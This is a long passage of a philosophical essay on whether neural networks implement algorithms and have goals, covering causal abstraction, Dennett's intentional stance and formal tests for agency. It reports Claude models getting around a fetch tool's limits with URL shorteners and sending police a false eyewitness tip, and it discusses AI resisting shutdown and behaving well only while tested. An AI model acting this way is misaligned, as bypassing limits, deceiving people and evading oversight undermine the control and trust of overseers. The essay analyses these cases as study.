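They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and then for ways to read the units in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 readings each, not counting readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them.

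When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network has less spare capacity. Still, in a larger network trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

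Some of these explanations are compatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network could hold the same intermediate result in two places. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable. Two different algorithms can also both score perfectly, which is more troubling. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter tests might help, since interchange scores don't check everything that causal abstraction requires. They also consider the possibility that no test will leave just one explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

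### Allowing only linear maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested it on networks whose algorithm they already knew. The task was to say whether

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆).

One algorithm works out the two bracketed parts and then checks whether at least one is true. The other checks whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the other two pairs matches, and returns true only if both checks pass. The two algorithms always give the same answer. The researchers trained some networks to follow the first algorithm and others to follow the second. They ran interchange interventions during training and adjusted the weights until the networks responded as the chosen algorithm would.

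| Algorithm trained into the network | Linear score for that algorithm | Linear score for the other |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 100% | about 75% |
| Second | about 100% | about 65% |

These scores are for the second layer, where the researchers had trained the network to run the algorithm. Non-linear maps removed almost all of the difference, so only linear maps identified the right algorithm. This is good evidence that linearity can track something in the network. But the training had tied the algorithm's variables to whole neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map. A network that stored the same variables in a curved arrangement might fail the linear test while running the same algorithm.

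Linear maps can also find too much. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model that writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and nothing in the network reads it. Let g be its activation, and let n be the activation along the direction that controls the verb. Suppose that n is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones. A 45-degree rotation gives the coordinates

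u = (g + n)/√2 and v = (n − g)/√2.

For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −0.5, but g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". If we run the model on "the man", replace u with its value from "the woman" and rotate back, we get g = 0 and n = 0.5. The model now writes "are", so the subject's gender appears to control the verb, even though the neuron that records gender does nothing.

An ordinary run would show that this rule is false, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". But if the idle neuron recorded number instead of gender, the rule would be correct on ordinary runs too, and the map could still treat the neuron as helping to choose the verb. In experiments on verb agreement and two-digit addition, Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found features that combine unrelated directions in this way, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

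Whether a later layer can extract a variable with a weighted sum is a fact about the network. Linear maps can't test the further claim that the network computes only with such variables, because using them presupposes it. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps' scores followed the model's progress more closely than non-linear maps' scores did. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

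### Limiting complexity and testing on new inputs

We could limit how complex a map may be instead of banning non-linear maps. Researchers faced a similar choice with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable out of a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the variable on its own, so researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues consider that debate unresolved.

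In the Pythia experiment, a limit of eight layers would have let the algorithm match an untrained model, but a limit of one layer would not. The network itself doesn't determine which limit is right. We could avoid choosing a limit by reporting the best score at each level of complexity. Once we had chosen a measure of complexity, those scores would be facts about the network, and they do change as the network learns. But a different measure could rank the algorithms differently. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, since Méloux and colleagues found that it failed to single out one explanation even in their small networks.

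*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a more specific limit. Its maps are linear and can't lengthen any vector, so they can't magnify small differences between activations. If a network has shrunk the differences that carry some information to almost nothing, this limit makes the information harder for a map to recover. Even so, more than one map can match the same network to the same algorithm.

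Another proposal is to accept a map only if it works on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the maps, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps scored fairly well. The maps for the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names, whereas the trained model handled new names in a way both kinds of map could use.

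This is one of the better restrictions, because a map can fail it regardless of what the investigator hopes to find. But the investigator still has to decide which inputs count as new, and passing doesn't show that the algorithm is the only one that fits. In the experiment with two known algorithms, the objects were random lists of numbers, so the test objects were almost certainly all new. Non-linear maps still matched both algorithms to the same network.

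Untrained networks can serve as a check on all of these methods, as they did in the first tests of distributed alignment search. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one measures how much the map can do by itself, which depends on the map and the task, not on anyone's preferences. But the comparison can't be part of the definition of running an algorithm, because whether one network runs an algorithm shouldn't depend on what happens in another.

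### Natural states and independent content

We could also require the map to respect natural similarities among the network's states, as Godfrey-Smith proposed for Putnam's rock. In the hand-built network from the previous section, the swap on the base (1, 1, 0, 1) left the first hidden layer in exactly the state that the input (1, 0, 0, 1) produces. The theorem's maps instead pair every mixed code with activations that the network doesn't otherwise reach, so the requirement may seem to exclude these maps.

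Requiring every swap to produce a state that some input produces exactly would be too strict, since activations in a large network carry many other details. But if the state only has to be close to such a state, the theorem's map can pass. In the example with four inputs, we could pair the code (4, 2) with activations extremely close to those for (1, 1), which also give "yes". The shape of the map then seems unnatural, because it gives almost identical activations the very different codes (4, 2) and (4, 4). A rule against such jumps would concern the network's own states, but someone would have to decide how sudden a jump is too sudden, which is again the problem of limiting complexity.

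The last proposal is to rule out some maps by using what the network's states represent. If something other than the algorithm determined that a state meant "these two objects are the same", we could reject any map that gave it a different meaning. But it is hard to say what would determine the meaning. The information a state carries isn't enough, because each coordinate in the theorem's map carries complete information about the input. The state's causal role isn't enough either. Geiger and colleagues explain that if causal role determines content, a state's content depends on which algorithm the system implements, so using content to choose the algorithm would be circular.

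A state's content might instead depend on the network's history, surroundings or users. That could rule out some maps, but which algorithm the network runs would then no longer be intrinsic to it.

### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation. They think a computational explanation should let us predict what would happen if we changed something, and the theorem's maps give perfect predictions for every intervention they cover. They also suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm. So they accept a definition of implementation that is easy to meet, and place the stricter demands on explanation.

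The theorem offers an odd kind of control, however, because whoever builds the map has to run the algorithm first. In the example with four inputs, we could make the network answer "yes" by setting V to 1 only because we had already worked out that the algorithm would answer "yes" and had paired the code with suitable activations. Copeland's complaint about Putnam's rock therefore applies here too.

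A map built this way also gives no guidance about inputs its builder left out. Geiger and colleagues argue that we nearly always want an explanation to cover such inputs, because we see only a small sample of what a system does, may want to know how it will behave after more training, and often care about tasks without precise boundaries. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If we explain this by saying that she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect her to succeed with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, our explanation was wrong, or at least too general.

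On this account, a network can implement an algorithm that doesn't explain the network's behavior. The algorithm is explanatory if its variables correspond to states that the network uses to process new inputs. Which new inputs matter depends partly on our interests, so two researchers could reasonably offer different algorithms for the same network, though whether the algorithms' predictions come true isn't up to the researchers.

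Some evidence suggests that algorithms found inside language models help predict the models' behavior. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when a model would give a wrong answer. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price was between two others. The researchers first used linear maps to find the activations that matched an algorithm's variables on familiar questions. They then made the questions less familiar, for example by replacing the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign, and the model became less accurate.

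In their most successful method, they took the activations for a key variable from the model's run on an unfamiliar question and inserted them into its runs on familiar questions that it had answered correctly. If the model then tended to give the answer it had given to the unfamiliar question, they predicted that this answer was right, because a model still using the algorithm should have stored the right value in those activations. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked correct answers above wrong ones. On unfamiliar inputs, this method improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods, which relied on the model's confidence or on activations chosen without regard to their causal role. On familiar inputs, methods based on causal variables did about as well as the model's confidence or slightly better.

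This supports the idea that a well-chosen algorithm can help us predict what a network does in cases beyond those used to find the algorithm. But Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and started from algorithms that other researchers had already tested, so their results don't show how well a rival algorithm, or a non-linear map, would have predicted the same mistakes. Researchers could test this on the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to follow a known algorithm. If the known algorithm and a rival predicted a network's mistakes equally well, we couldn't use generalisation to determine which one the network had learned.

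## Is having a goal more than being predictable as if one had it?

Goals raise much the same problem as algorithms. Someone who says that the CoinRun agent wants to go right expects it to keep going right on levels it has never seen. Many people would add that the agent goes right because it has the goal, so the goal must be more than the agent's predictability. Dennett (1981) disagrees in *True Believers*, holding that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

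Dennett compares three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume the system will do what it was designed to do. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the method fails if the clock is broken.

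From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. By default, we assume it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as someone having lied to it. The method is often imprecise. We can rarely use it to predict a chess player's exact move, but we can use it to narrow dozens of legal moves down to about half a dozen.

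People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance toward a system, but Dennett thinks it is an objective fact whether the stance would successfully predict the system's behavior. On this view, a goal isn't observer-relative in the way that money is.

### One incident, three stances

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models. In one, Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which loads web pages. These services replace a web address with a shorter one that leads to the same page. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

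From the physical stance, we describe this as arithmetic. Claude's instructions and the tool's earlier replies become activations, the weights turn these into probabilities for the next piece of text, and the resulting text contains a shortened address. To predict that output, we would have to do all the arithmetic, which amounts to running the model, and we would have to do it again if one word of the instructions changed.

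From the design stance, we would have predicted that the limits would hold, since that is what limits are for. When they don't, we look for a fault, either in a tool that let the shortened addresses through or in the training of a model that tried them. (It is less clear what a trained model is designed to do than what a clock is designed to do, because nobody wrote its weights.)

From the intentional stance, Claude wanted to read a page, believed that the tool wouldn't load it from the usual address, and believed that a shortened address would work. This description is much shorter than the arithmetic, and it predicts that Claude would have looked for another way to reach the page if someone had blocked the shortening services, and would have stopped trying if someone had pasted the page's contents into the conversation. A rival account is that training left Claude with a habit of trying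 a shortened address whenever a request fails. In that case, Claude might have kept trying shortened addresses even when it already had the contents. We would need further experiments to find out which account predicts better.

Other cases are harder to interpret. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a story on the same report by the Indian news agency IANS, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank. A language model can't have seen anyone in the area. We could say it wanted to mislead the police, or that it wanted to complete a form and had no belief about whether anyone would read it.

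More evidence might decide between these readings, but Dennett doesn't think it always has to. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. A stricter realist would say that these people do have particular beliefs, but that the intentional stance can't identify them.

### The lectern and the Martians

Critics object that this makes it far too easy to have beliefs and desires. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

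Dennett replies that treating the lectern as an agent gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew it would stay still and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

But perhaps that is only because we aren't clever enough to use physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by tracking particles, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. If people have beliefs only because others need the intentional stance to predict them, then people would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

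Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of her fingers and vocal cords. She or any number of other brokers could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been about the same. The Martians can predict each case but don't see what the cases have in common.

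He also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear a woman say on the telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and should buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the route, and can't understand how the human made it with so little information.

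This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs depend on the observer's limitations, but it doesn't exclude thermostats, which Dennett accepts as the least interesting believers. We might grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but he points out that they have very little content. Its states are about heat only because it is connected to a boiler. If we connected the same mechanism to other equipment, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

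Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise people shivering, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that it could do without internal changes. Eventually, only one interpretation of its states is practical, although others remain possible in principle. A system that supports detailed attributions must therefore have a complicated interior, even though Dennett defines belief by what we can predict.

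Counting so many things as believers is therefore fairly harmless, because saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees commits us to almost nothing else. But it also means that we learn little from hearing that a system "wants" something until we know how much we can predict from that. Saying that the agent wants to go right may be more like saying what a thermostat wants than what a stockbroker wants.

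### When is a pattern real?

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) gives a more exact test. It starts with pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row repeats ten black dots and then ten white ones, which produces five black bars, but random errors have changed some of the dots. We can always describe a picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows some description of the data that is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

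We can calculate how much the bars save. If each dot has a probability q of being wrong, the most efficient way of recording the errors takes on average

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

That is about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are. At 50% it is the full 900 bits, so mentioning the bars saves nothing and the pattern is gone.

Dennett then applies the test to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of cells into a working computer that plays chess. To predict its next move, we could apply the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or we could look for a good chess move. The comparison suits neural networks because nothing in the Game of Life is hidden, yet someone who knew the state of every cell could still overlook the chess player.

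Although patterns of this kind don't depend on observers, two observers can find different ones in the same data. In Dennett's example, both patterns are real. Jones sees the bars and accepts a high rate of error. Brown has also found some order in the errors, so he uses a more complicated description and is wrong less often. Both can make money by betting on the next dot, and Jones may make just as much as Brown because his predictions take less work.

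The same can happen when Brown and Jones interpret a person, whom Dennett calls Ella. Brown's account of her beliefs and desires implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his error as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. Over a lifetime, the two accounts might predict her behavior equally well, and Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then make one of them the true account of her mind.

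The philosopher Donald Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because Jones and Brown expect different things to happen. So the goals they attribute to Ella aren't relative in the way velocity is either, since no rule converts Brown's account into Jones's.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) argues that *Real Patterns* leaves it unclear how realist Dennett is about beliefs. It proposes measuring how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. Such a test would probably also exclude Putnam's rock, since a program that sorted the rock's physical states into his groups would need a long list of those states.

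### Agent or device?

Dennett doesn't say how to calculate whether the intentional stance does better than the alternatives, but Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) offer a way in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. Any system can be described in both ways. A stone is easier to describe as a device, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it falls along a parabola. The network that chose moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo only reacts to the position on the board, but it is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and a description of its reactions would be a huge list of weights.

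To compare the descriptions, they collect many possible devices and many possible agents, and calculate how probable each collection makes the observed behaviour. If they start by treating "agent" and "device" as equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents, and M_d is the same for the devices.

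Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device chooses its next move from its last move and what is in front of it. Each agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually takes a best step toward it. The table gives the scores −ln M_d and −ln M_g. A lower score is better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

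| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |
| Toward one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

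The triangle that went straight to a balloon was about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. Even the one that took a long detour counted as an agent, because few devices would have reached the balloon at all.

The last two rows show the same path. It looks like the work of a device if agents must keep the same goal throughout, but like the work of an agent if they can change goals. The triangle that turned at each wall raises a similar problem. Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals they allowed. The test showed that treating the triangle as a device predicts its path better than assuming it wants a balloon, and the result might have been different with a longer list of goals.

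Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability, which takes into account the observer's biases and background knowledge. Once someone has fixed the lists and the starting probabilities, the answer can be calculated, but nothing in the triangle determines what should be on the lists.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a list that contains every possible program, with shorter programs counting as more likely. This seems less arbitrary, but it weakens the distinction between agents and devices, because the list includes a program that takes any goal and works out how to pursue it. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description, however long we watch. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which sharpens the distinction but gives the observer another choice to make.

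### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask whether we can consistently describe a system as an agent, not whether that is the best description of it. They assume that we already know the system's whole policy.

To attribute beliefs and a goal to the system, we imagine an environment that it could be in, together with a signal that sometimes indicates success. The imagined environment represents what the system believes, and the signal represents what it wants. The attribution is permissible if the policy π is optimal in the imagined environment ε, meaning that for every other policy π′,

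P(at least one success | π, ε) ≥ P(at least one success | π′, ε).

The real environment doesn't come into it, so the system's supposed beliefs can be wildly false.

Every system has at least one permissible attribution. For example, we can say that it believes it will fail whatever it does. Every policy then has probability 0 of success, so every policy is optimal. This case is trivial, but McGregor and colleagues also prove that for any deterministic policy, there is an imagined environment in which that policy is the only optimal one.

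A doorbell rings when someone presses the button and is otherwise silent. We can say that it believes it has some chance of success at every moment until it makes a mistake, either by failing to ring after a press or by ringing without one, and no chance after that. A perfectly rational agent with those beliefs would behave exactly like the doorbell.

A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because a mixture of policies is never better than the best of them. So the systems whose behaviour a goal could fully determine are exactly the ones that don't act randomly, and not acting randomly has little to do with agency.

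Behaviour still doesn't determine a unique goal. In the doorbell's case, the goal and beliefs determine the behaviour, but many other combinations of goals and beliefs would lead to the same behaviour. Inferring rewards from behaviour is already hard when we know what environment an agent is in, and it is harder here because the beliefs can vary too.

McGregor and colleagues show that, for a system with no limits on its reasoning, requiring its beliefs to change sensibly as it receives evidence doesn't rule out any attributions. If an attribution is permissible now, it stays permissible after we update the beliefs by Bayes's rule, as long as we also assume that the system hasn't yet succeeded.

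The extra assumption makes sense because the system needs to succeed only once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded, in which case action A would make it succeed again. In the other 10% of cases, it needs action B to succeed. It should choose B, because a second success adds nothing.

In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that their results call into question whether agents can in principle be distinguished from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. But the doorbell's strange beliefs just list everything it does, so describing it as an agent is no shorter than describing it as a device, and a comparison that penalises long descriptions would not favour calling it an agent. The theorem is a stronger objection to the idea that a system has a goal whenever its behaviour is consistent with having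 one. That idea fails for much the same reason as the simple mapping account of computing.

McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't determine which attributions are better or more natural. They suspect the answer involves the limits of real agents. Their result about updating can fail when a system has limited memory, so these limits may rule out some attributions that the framework would otherwise allow.

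### Quasi-desires and inner causes

Chalmers's quasi-interpretivism is a way to use the intentional stance without deciding what real beliefs are. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it, and he defines quasi-desires the same way. Someone who thinks that real desires require consciousness can still agree that Claude had a quasi-desire to load a web page. But the definition needs some standard for good interpretations, because without one the doorbell would have a quasi-desire to avoid mistakes.

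Representationalists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, think that to have a goal, a system must have an internal state with the right causal role as well as behaviour that fits the goal. Suppose two programs play noughts and crosses identically, but one searches for moves that lead to a win and the other looks up each position in a table. A representationalist can say that only the first has winning as its goal. If we consider only how they play, we have to interpret both the same way.

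Dennett thinks a clear pattern in behaviour needn't come from an equally clear structure inside. He makes a second set of barred pictures by scattering black dots most densely around five lines and then repeatedly sharpening the contrast. These look much like the first set, but no step used a rule about ten black dots and ten white ones. Similarly, a network's behaviour might fit a single goal even if the network contains only many small tendencies that usually promote the same outcome. Dennett would say that such a network has a goal, while a representationalist would deny it.

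Language models raise difficulties for both sides. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe coding agents in terms of beliefs and desires, because these agents break a task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, and current agents typically start each session without memory of earlier ones. Small changes in a prompt can also produce very different behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

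They suggest two possible replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own goals, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie all the different behaviour. These replies differ on how many agents there are and what they want, though both could fit the same conversations.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle more easily whether a model has goals, because researchers can examine everything inside it. But researchers would still need a mapping to identify an internal state as a goal. Under the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, with no limit on that mapping, the same network can match both an algorithm that has a variable called "goal" and one that doesn't. Representationalists must therefore restrict the mappings before they can say that the network really has the goal.

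### Do arguments about AI risk need real goals?

A common argument about AI risk is that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both would help it achieve the goal. This argument may not depend on whether the goal is real. If a system blocks every attempt to switch it off, people are in the same danger whether it has a desire or only a quasi-desire.

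But the argument does need more than a goal that fits the system's behaviour. A doorbell's behaviour also fits a goal, but nobody expects the doorbell to resist being disconnected.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a more useful notion, in which a system is goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. Of the two programs that play noughts and crosses, the one that searches for winning moves would adapt if we gave it new rules, while the one with the table would play as before. The doorbell fails this test because we can't use its supposed goal to predict what it will do in new circumstances until someone has found out what it does in them.

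If a system is goal-directed in Shah's sense and we know its goal, we can predict how it will respond when someone tries to switch it off. But we can't tell from this notion alone whether a particular system is goal-directed. We can check predictions only in circumstances we have tried. For example, the goal "get the coin" predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour very well until someone moved the coin. To justify a prediction about untried circumstances, we need other evidence, such as how the system works inside or how similar systems have generalised.

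Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He argues that systems that can do long and difficult tasks will tend to want things in this sense, because these tasks involve unexpected obstacles and a system that gave up at each one would never finish. Claude's use of shortened addresses to get around a limit looks like a small example. Such workarounds help a system finish tasks, but this one also worried Anthropic.

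Soares's argument supports the claim that capable systems will be persistent, but it doesn't establish which goals they will pursue. An agent that gets around every obstacle to fixing a piece of software might stop as soon as the software works, or as soon as its user tells it to. It poses the danger described in the risk argument only if it treats the person trying to stop it as another obstacle. That depends on its goal, and two different goals can lead to the same actions throughout a long task unless someone interrupts the agent.

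Neither notion is much help in recognising a system that behaves well only while people are testing it, because it would behave exactly like a trustworthy system in every test. Even someone who thinks a goal is only a pattern in behaviour would then have a reason to look inside the system, because its internal states might be the only evidence of how the pattern continues after testing.

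## Does the answer change with where the system's boundary is drawn?

To look inside a system for its goals, we need to know where the system begins and ends. This is unclear even for a thermostat, which could mean the unit on the wall, the unit together with the heater, or both together with the people who designed them. Abel and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent depends on this choice and three others, and that the four choices together make up a reference frame.

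### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues use Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition of agency, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that we can't check any of these conditions without making a choice of our own.

The boundary determines what counts as the system's behaviour. A thermostat's output is an electrical signal if we draw the boundary around the wall unit, and heat if we include the heater. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick held in the hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. In a learning program, we could count all the layers of the neural network as part of the agent or only the last few, and this choice can change which policy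 is best for the agent.

To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, we have to choose which causal variables to describe. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. A thermostat is a less clear case. If we describe only the room's temperature and the heater, the cold appears to turn the heater on. If we add a variable for the thermostat's setting, the thermostat appears to play a part of its own, since the same cold would not have turned the heater on at a lower setting.

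To decide whether the thermostat has a goal, we need a standard for what counts as pursuing one, such as Dennett's. Without a standard, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees would count as having the goal of reaching 20 degrees, just as the lectern would count as having the goal of staying where it is.

Whether the thermostat adapts depends on whether adapting means changing its output or changing the rule that produces it. The thermostat turns the heater on when it's cold and off when it's warm, but it always responds to a given temperature in the same way, so it adapts only in the first sense.

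### A test for agents

Abel and colleagues take their point about causal variables from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

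0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. We can test whether the mouse is an agent, and what its goal is, in three steps:

1. Put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and let the mouse learn this over many trials. The best choice is now left. If the mouse switches, its policy depends on where the cheese tends to be.
2. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant, so that it ends up on a random side whatever it chooses. If its policy no longer responds to the location of the cheese, it was responding before only because its choice made a difference.
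3. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

A mouse that responds in these ways is an agent with cheese as its goal. Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where the boundary is drawn. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

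Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most policies learned from rewards. The CoinRun agent's weights stayed fixed after training, so it would presumably have kept pressing the same buttons if someone had reversed the game's controls. Training with reversed controls would have produced a different policy. By this test, the training process is an agent but the trained network isn't.

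The result also depends on which variables we include. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. If we include all three, the test identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings instead, the goal becomes a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues find none of these descriptions unreasonable, and conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal is "frame-dependent".

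The test's result can also depend on how we write the causal model, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out. The test separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from mechanism variables, such as how slippery the ice is, which describe how the ordinary ones depend on each other. But Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, and we can write essentially the same model with or without mechanism variables. Their algorithm finds an agent in one version of the mouse example and none in the other.

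This matters for language models, whose weights also stay fixed during a conversation. If someone tells a model that two buttons have swapped functions, it may start pressing the other one. The model's rule for turning text into actions hasn't changed if we treat the message as an ordinary input. But if we treat the message as news that a mechanism has changed, the model has adapted its policy and looks like an agent.

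### Relative or arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary. This is a stronger claim than saying that agency depends on those choices. They show that each choice has more than one plausible option, but a choice is arbitrary only if there is no good reason to prefer one option to another. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be one. If some frames predict better than others, the choice between them isn't arbitrary.

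Some of the choices also seem to change the question rather than the answer. Asking whether the wall unit is an agent is different from asking whether the unit and its designers together are an agent. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument also rests on the other three conditions. But the same objection seems to apply to adaptivity. Everyone can agree that the thermostat's output changes with the temperature and that its rule doesn't, so the only dispute is over the word "adaptive". The descriptions of the thermometer don't conflict either, since someone with the full causal model can work out what the test would find if we left a variable out.

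This is harder to say about the standard for meaningful goals, because two people could agree about everything a thermostat would do in any circumstances and still disagree about whether it has a goal.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They prefer to classify systems by how those systems process information. Class I systems respond directly to their inputs and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. Class III systems have rules that change as a result of the system's own activity. Kagan and colleagues consider this kind of change necessary but not sufficient for agency.

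One reply is that a quantity such as velocity can be relative without depending on anyone's perspective. Similarly, the thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test on its own and passes it when its designers are included, no matter who applies the test. Even a standard for goals can work this way, since anyone can calculate Orseau and colleagues' odds once someone has chosen the lists of agents and devices.

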